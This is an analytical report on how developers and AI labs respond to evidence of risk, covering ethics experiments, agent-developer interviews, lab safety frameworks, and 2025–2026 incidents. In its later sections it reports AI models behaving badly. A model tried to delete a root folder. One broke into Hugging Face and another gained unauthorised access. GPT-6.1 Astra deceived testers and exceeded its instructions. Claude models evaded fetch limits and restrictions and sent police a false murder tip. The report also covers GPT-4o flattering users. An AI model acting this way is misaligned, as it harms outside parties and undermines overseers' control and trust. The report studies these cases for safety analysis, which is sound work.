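Reminding software developers of their professional duties also seems to have little effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. Of these participants, 78 were randomly chosen to learn that the company's culture was built on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and to see a short version of the code. The other 90 learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

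The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics said they would build software to cheat a test, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

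Those figures are 43% and 38%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points fewer cheats to 24 points more, so the code could still have a modest benefit. The comparison was also a weak test, because the control group had been told about ethical standards too, and the researchers could not check whether the professionals had read the full code. Most participants already considered ethical behaviour important, so they probably learned little from the code.

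A real example may have more influence than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But this comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. Showing an account of the scandal to randomly chosen developers would be an easy way to test whether the example itself changes decisions.

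### How developers of AI agents decide which risks to address

These experiments show little about why developers act on some risks and not others. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out several steps towards a goal with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They also chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and described its possible causes and consequences and what they had done about it.

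According to Lee and colleagues, developers act on a risk only if they notice it (awareness), want to deal with it (motivation) and have some way of doing so (ability). These stages correspond roughly to the parts of the rule for when a firm should act. Awareness concerns the chance of harm, motivation concerns whether the loss seems large enough to justify the cost, and ability concerns how much of the harm a safeguard would remove and at what price.

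The developers were well aware of how their agents could fail. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate results, which get worse when an agent builds each step on the last, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. One agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files. Few developers discussed wider effects such as job losses. The developers had little guidance on what to look for, because hardly anyone senior had built such products before.

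Once the developers knew about a risk, they mostly judged it by how it could affect the product. The table shows how many mentioned each reason for acting or holding back.

| Reason to act on a risk | Developers (of 35) | Reason to hold back | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its job badly | 14 | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Users might not trust or use it | 13 | Another team or person is responsible | 15 |
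| Serious failures after launch | 12 | The agent would perform less well | 12 |
| Legal or financial penalties | 11 | Other business priorities | 10 |
| Clients' concerns or business aims | 9 | Lack of time | 9 |

One developer prioritized preventing leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients were always concerned about them. Another put off addressing the risk that users would trust the agent too much, because that risk came much later in the product plans. Both risks could harm people outside the company, but only the leaks immediately threatened sales.

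Some developers wanted to fix a problem but lacked the authority. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer had to work around it. Other developers were content to leave a risk to someone else. One described himself as "the tech guy" and thought the organisation should handle regulatory questions.

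Developers who were willing and allowed to act often found that the available safeguards made the agent less useful. Fifteen made their agents more predictable by limiting how freely the agents could respond, and one replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Eight restricted which tools the agent could use or how, and seven required a person to approve or revise what it did. Customers buy agents largely because agents can work alone on varied tasks. A safeguard that takes away much of that ability may cost the company more than the harm it prevents, at least if the company counts only its own losses.

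Other safeguards did not work reliably. Several teams used a second AI model to check the first one's work, but the checker could also make mistakes. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent in this way, and ten had trouble measuring risks. Without a good test, developers cannot tell whether a safeguard has helped, and they have a harder time persuading a manager to pay for it.

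Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody knew how to fix it. Giving a problem priority may mean studying it further or assigning more people to it, which makes sense when there is no cheap fix yet. Their ranking may therefore be consistent with the rule for acting, even though that rule gives a firm less reason to buy a safeguard that hardly works.

These interviews are better evidence of how developers reason than of how often each reason decides the outcome. The table counts the people who raised each subject, so a developer who did not mention deadlines may still have been rushing to meet one. Everyone interviewed had already worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers. They also all worked for IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses. A company whose customers care less about security might ignore some of the risks that IBM's developers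 addressed.

One experiment suggests that people in business respond to a warning about a risk partly because the risk could harm their company. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether fictional companies should use AI to hire staff or approve loans. In each case the AI treated men and women unequally. Before the second case, a randomly chosen third read an essay arguing that AI could never be free of bias, another third read one arguing that AI could still be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

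The first essay lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations and raised their estimates of the likelihood of lawsuits and bad publicity by 0.19 standard deviations. The second essay raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations and made managers think those problems were less likely. These results fit what the IBM developers said, but they don't prove that fear of lawsuits drove the recommendations, because the essays could have changed the fear and the recommendations separately. The managers were also judging imaginary companies, so part of the change could have come from managers giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

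The managers' more cautious choice would not necessarily have been fairer. The cases used figures from real research, in which the existing process produced even more unequal results than the AI. So some managers who read that AI could never be free of bias recommended keeping the more biased option.

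## What labs did with evidence of misuse risk

Frontier labs regularly test their models for misuse risk, the risk that people could use them to make weapons or break into computers. In the public cases from 2025 and 2026, labs that found worrying results nearly always responded. They mostly added safeguards or restricted access to the dangerous ability, then released the model or continued the research. The best-documented exception came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work on a model called Astra and delayed its release.

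None of these cases is an experiment, and most of the evidence comes from the labs' own accounts.

### Why lab cases are weaker than trials

The lab cases have no control group. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with one set of test results, and nobody can observe what the company would have done if the results had been more reassuring.

Labs also influence how much information they get, because they choose how hard to look for dangerous abilities in their own models. A lab that looks harder probably cares more about safety to begin with. If labs with more evidence of danger also take more precautions, that concern for safety could explain both the evidence and the precautions.

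Outsiders see only the cases that somebody makes public. A lab that found a danger and ignored it has little reason to say so, which would make labs look more responsive than they are. But a lab that dropped a model because of a danger might also keep silent, to avoid alarming customers or helping competitors. It is hard to know which happens more often.

Evidence also tends to arrive with other pressures. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes one such week. On Monday 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some new encryption standards. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, and eight technology companies backed the call. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security firms soared. By Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI were issuing a joint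 statement to calm people. If either lab changed its behaviour that week, the cause could have been the mathematical finding, government pressure, the market reaction or press coverage.

A case is more informative if the lab had published in advance how it would respond to a certain result and then responded that way within days of getting it, because other causes are less likely to explain the response.

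### How a safety framework turns evidence into action

A safety framework is a set of published rules in which a lab describes dangerous capabilities and promises certain safeguards or limits if its tests find them in a model. The lab therefore decides roughly how much risk justifies a safeguard before it has a launch date to meet.

Test results are often unclear, so a lab's safety decisions depend heavily on what its policy requires when it isn't sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. If a policy required protections only after a model was shown to have reached the threshold, a lab could delay them until it had proof.

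OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In both companies, the people who find the evidence usually don't have the authority to decide.

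A lab can also change its rules, as OpenAI did when it updated its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Part of this difference is only in the labels, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, but the exception for rivals' releases did loosen the rules. OpenAI also moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in political campaigns, out of the framework and into its terms of service.

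In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, and added a separate document on how it meets Californian and European law. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic loosened its commitments more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. It dropped that general promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".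 It argues that if careful labs stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations. By "most powerful" it means roughly models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have good safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often not know whether these conditions hold, because labs keep a lot secret from each other. The promise may therefore rarely apply, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

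GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gave the new approach a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the regular public risk reports that came with the change, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep.

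Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar qualification. In the September 2025 version, the company describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one lab adopted them. All three labs have made some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. In the experiments on European firms, news about competitors changed investment plans. At a lab with rules like these, similar news could cancel the effect of evidence that a model is dangerous.

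### Biological risk: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It was worried that a model might help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but it adopted them for Opus 4 without having determined whether that model needed them.

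Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. The weights take up so much space that copying them out at that speed would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

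Anthropic described the extra computing required as moderate and expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions. Otherwise, little changed for customers. The protections did not cover other kinds of misuse or single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin.

The company had started work on these safeguards long before it needed them. Anthropic's online policy history (2026) includes plans for them from October 2024. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began to implement them when Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, because it expected later models to be more dangerous. By May 2025 it had already done much of the work, so even a small chance of harm would have justified turning the protections on. The earlier decision to spend months building them on the basis of a forecast was a bigger commitment,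 and anyone who looked only at the launch would miss it.

Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the weights, from the threats the standard had to cover. It argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That may be right, but when a lab relaxes a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has understood the risk better or just found the standard inconvenient.

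OpenAI faced a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other software on its own. Under the company's framework, a model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the model's system card, a document on its testing and safeguards, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this but would treat the model as High as a precaution. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included training the agent to refuse suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. One member of OpenAI's staff said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without the safeguards.

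Whether new evidence prompted the decision is less clear. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released three months before without a High rating. OpenAI may have worried more about a model that could act on its own. It had also announced in June that it was preparing safeguards, so it may have waited until they were ready. The review also noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating requires. Three weeks after that decision, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason.

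Both labs took precautions before they were convinced of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of a belief–action gap. But they already had safeguards that allowed them to release the models, so the cases don't show what either lab would have done with equally worrying evidence and no safeguards ready.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing dangerous training data

Classifiers and account bans work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. The Chinese lab Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run a copy without these checks. Safeguards for such a model have to be built into the model itself.

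To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Removing the material doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained). Whether Moonshot made the world safer depends partly on which tasks the model could no longer do. The loss could matter a great deal if they were the hardest and most damaging attacks, but if they were a random selection, an attacker could often succeed by trying again or choosing another target.

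Unlike most lab cases, this one includes a comparison of the model with and without the safeguard. It shows how removing the safeguard affected the model, but not how evidence of risk affected Moonshot. There is no public record of who at the company saw the evidence or whether anyone proposed keeping the weights private.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. It cannot withdraw them, and a skilled user could train the model further on the material that Moonshot removed. The measure doesn't seem to have hurt the company much commercially. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with public weights on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

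### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

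The government knew about this work well before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing it privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that their progress was much faster than expected. The labs thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed them (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

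The NSA had reportedly asked for more than disclosure. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article based on anonymous sources. According to the article, the agency had asked both labs weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the labs had publicly confirmed or denied this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied.

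In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The move will take a lot of engineering work, and the researchers give up some scientific credit by keeping their methods secret, but neither company has published cost figures.

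The companies did not announce a pause, and they defended testing their models for this ability. This is only weak evidence that the research continued as before, because the companies were consulting the government about what to disclose and when, and might not have announced a pause even if they had agreed to one.

Whether a pause would have been the right response depends mainly on how an adversary would get the same results. The labs argue that the weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, that others can find them too, and that early discovery gives defenders time to prepare. If they are right, a pause would prevent little harm, and a lab that rejected one would have no belief–action gap. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, though both have unusually powerful models. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would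 steal the labs' work. If theft is the more likely route, each new result adds to the danger, and a pause would prevent more harm. Better security, which the labs chose, would also help.

The government may have influenced other decisions without the public knowing. VandeHei's article reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, a claim interstice (2026) highlighted when reposting the article on the forum LessWrong. If officials stopped those releases, the public record understates how often evidence of misuse has prevented a model's release. The labs' own willingness to hold back would also be harder to judge, because the government would have made some of the decisions.

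### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best-documented case in which evidence of misuse risk interrupted a lab's work. In early August 2026, tests over a few days showed a large improvement in the model's hacking ability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. A model gets that rating if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

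Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development until it had the safeguards that its framework required. Over the next few weeks, the company announced these decisions:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
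| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The evidence of hacking ability did not cause all of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause to an incident shortly before, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, during a test. The decisions of 7 August are easier to link to the evidence about Astra, because OpenAI made them within a day of its conclusion and under rules it had already published. OpenAI also began to monitor all uses of Astra that involved software tools, which it had previously required only for certain training and tests.

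OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company has an interest in appearing to make sacrifices for safety, but it also gave a more useful figure. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated this as a fifth of an entire computing cluster. If monitored inference took up half of a lab's computing power, monitoring it would use about 10% of the total.

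OpenAI still planned to release Astra, 25 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But an attacker can try many times, so protection also depends on OpenAI noticing and stopping repeated attempts.

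Astra shows that a lab will accept weeks of delay when its own rules require safeguards it doesn't yet have. The delay ended once OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough, so it doesn't show whether the company would give up a model. Anthropic later made a more open-ended decision. In November 2026, it announced that it would pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

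### When safeguards are enough

Labs seem to prefer measures that let them release a model or continue the research. They can still be acting on what they know about the risks. If a safeguard with few drawbacks removes most of the danger, the losses from also withholding the model may far exceed the harm that withholding it would prevent.

Whether a lab releases a model after adding a safeguard depends on the danger that remains and on who would suffer the harm. In the invented example from earlier, an accident would cost the lab $2 billion and society as a whole, including the lab, $22 billion. Suppose that withholding the model would cost $500 million, whether counted for the lab alone or for society. The lab saves money by withholding it only if the remaining chance of an accident is above 25% ($500 million divided by $2 billion), but society benefits if that chance is above about 2.3%.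 At any risk between those two figures, a lab that considers only its own losses will add the safeguard and release the model, although society would be better off if the lab withheld it.

Outsiders therefore need to know how much risk a lab thinks remains after its safeguards. The public record of these cases mostly describes the safeguards the labs added, with figures for a few tests. Anthropic's current policy could help, because it requires a report every three to six months on the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. But Anthropic writes these reports itself. It must get an outside review only if a report covers its most powerful category of model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

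## What labs did when testing found unwanted behaviour

Labs also test whether their models flatter users, deceive them or do things they never asked for, even when nobody is trying to misuse the models. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o although some testers were uneasy about it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found deception. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests because its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

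The warning before OpenAI launched GPT-4o was vague, and the people who decided on the launch probably never believed it. Even so, of the cases here, this one looks most like a lab failing to act on a risk it believed was real. At Anthropic, at least one serious incident went unnoticed for months. Both labs say they acted once they had clear evidence.

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude on real websites |
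|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Tests found deception and actions beyond the task | Claude worked around restrictions and sent forms |
| Who had it | Expert testers, then managers | OpenAI's researchers and head of safety systems | Nobody at first, then Anthropic's investigators |
| Reasons not to act | Good test scores and satisfied users | A release planned for October | Minimal harm so far |
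| Decision | Launch, then withdraw | Don't release | Suspend live internet access in internal tests |
| Rule afterwards | Bad behaviour can block a launch | Stricter checks, starting in training | Access returns once monitoring works reliably |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the episode. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

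Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the model on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to it informally. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company measured deception and false statements mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for flattery, although its own guidelines told models to avoid it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

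OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some experts said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite its good results, and chose to launch it.

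The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

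OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and more testing. It didn't disclose the testers' unease until the second, longer account on 2 May. Without that account, outsiders would have concluded that nobody at the company had noticed a problem before the launch.

### How strong the warning was

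OpenAI described weighing the testers' concerns against the user trial, so the people who made the decision knew about them. But a tester who said the model felt "slightly off" could have meant a harmless change in style, and had not predicted that it would encourage someone to make a reckless decision. How much weight the remark deserved depends on how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could check this in its records, though five earlier updates would be too few to settle the question.

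The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and used such ratings to help judge user trials. A flattering model is likely to get good ratings in both training and trials. A short trial can't show whether people still enjoy the flattery a month later, or whether it leads them into bad decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious personality problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the estimated chance that it has a problem rises from 10% to 25%. If managers also think that users like 80% of good updates but only 30% of bad ones, a favourable trial would lower their estimate to 11%. But if users like flattering updates as often as good ones, a favourable trial is no evidence against flattery, and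 the estimate should stay at 25%.

Suppose holding the update back would cost OpenAI $2 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if there was a problem. The company should hold it back if the chance of a problem is above 20%. Managers who misread the trial would put the chance at 11% and launch, which would be the right decision if the chance really were 11%.

OpenAI probably went ahead with the launch because its testers' warning changed its beliefs too little, not because it believed the warning and failed to act on it. This interpretation relies on OpenAI's own account of its reasoning, written after the launch went wrong. Managers may have been keener to launch than the company admitted, or hindsight may have made a passing remark sound like a warning.

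Earlier, OpenAI's managers may have believed the risk was serious but not acted on it. Staff had been discussing flattery, and the company's researchers were studying whether people became emotionally reliant on its models, but the launch tests covered neither subject. Testing would have been a small burden compared with a failed update to a product that 500 million people used every week, so if managers thought the risk was serious, their own aims called for a test. They may instead have thought it was minor. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

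After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good, and began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. These rules address the April mistake directly, but someone still has to decide how concerned testers must be before a launch is blocked.

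### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar decision about a much bigger release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Astra, which OpenAI had delayed in August because of its hacking ability, had come out earlier in September as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new version was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

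On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the person who gave them (summarised in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

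OpenAI launched in 2025 but held back in 2026, possibly in part because its rules had changed. Before the GPT-4o episode, it used bad results on deception tests mostly to track progress. Afterwards, it promised that such results could block a launch. That promise gave Jain's team an agreed basis for objecting, which the GPT-4o testers had lacked.

OpenAI then extended its rules to earlier stages of a model's development. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that labs should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate precautions for research, use inside the company and public release. For models that staff use internally, these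 include alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI published these rules seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so they could explain that decision only if staff were already applying similar rules.

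The problem was also more serious in 2026. Flattery can hurt people, and ChatGPT had a great many users, but a capable model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can do damage that nobody asked for. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking, and a successor with similar skills and less respect for instructions might cause another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The evidence was also clearer, because researchers had seen the deception in their tests and did not have to interpret a colleague's feeling that something was off.

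How much OpenAI had to lose by delaying is a less convincing explanation. It had less to lose in 2026 than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, that same month, and competitors were also being cautious. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping. But OpenAI had even less to lose by delaying the GPT-4o update in 2025, since it expected users to find the update fairly subtle and the old version worked well. If this had been the deciding factor, OpenAI would have been more likely to delay in 2025 than in 2026.

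Customers' preferences probably mattered more. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least at first, so acting on the warning seemed bad for the product. Few businesses want software that lies about its work or opens apps without permission, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The IBM developers described earlier were also most ready to act when the two kinds of reason agreed. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people.

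The best explanations seem to be that the problem was severe and the evidence was clear, and the 2025 rule probably made it easier to act. The recent break-in at Hugging Face must also have made everyone more alert. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI was already adding controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Either GPT-6.1 Astra was too far along to benefit from these controls or they did not work well enough.

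OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between about two and six weeks after its predecessor was due. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models on 17 November, so the company did not fall far behind. OpenAI may have used the extra weeks to correct the problem. It had done something similar with a model designed for long tasks, which it stopped using internally after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests and found that improving results on them made the model safer in real use. Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same deception tests would show whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour or lowered its standard.

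### Claude's actions on real websites

The evidence about Claude came from records of what it had done during tests and internal use. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
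- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in earlier incidents in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems.

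Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In a test on 18 July, the model had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about the murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms altogether.

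In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began to change Claude's training. The suspension goes well beyond the police form, since it covers tests in which nothing had gone wrong. But it restricts Anthropic's testing, which is less of a burden on the company than withholding a product would be.

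### Slow detection and failure to act

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the full interval was longer. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

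Fortune gives the dates of the tip and the police notification, but not when Anthropic found the tip during those 81 days. If Anthropic found it in July, it knew for more than two months and told nobody outside the company, which would suggest a belief–action gap. If it found the tip only on 5 October, it was slow to notice but quick to act, which would not suggest a gap.

Slow detection is plausible because Anthropic's other checks were unlikely to catch the false tip. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic had also searched records of recent tests on unreleased models for escapes and faulty barriers. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and it had not escaped from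 anything, because the test involved using real web pages.

An earlier incident at Anthropic is a clearer example of slow detection. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Anthropic missed this. The company searched about 141,000 records in July, found three similar incidents and published them on 30 July, but the search left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering files for the outside evaluator METR.

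Anthropic therefore had a record of the January incident for about seven months before anyone there recognised it. After finding it, the company notified those affected and published an account by 9 September. It also searched more widely, covering roughly 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents of similar severity. Almost all of the delay in this case came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. METR's request for files may have done more to reveal it than Anthropic's own search.

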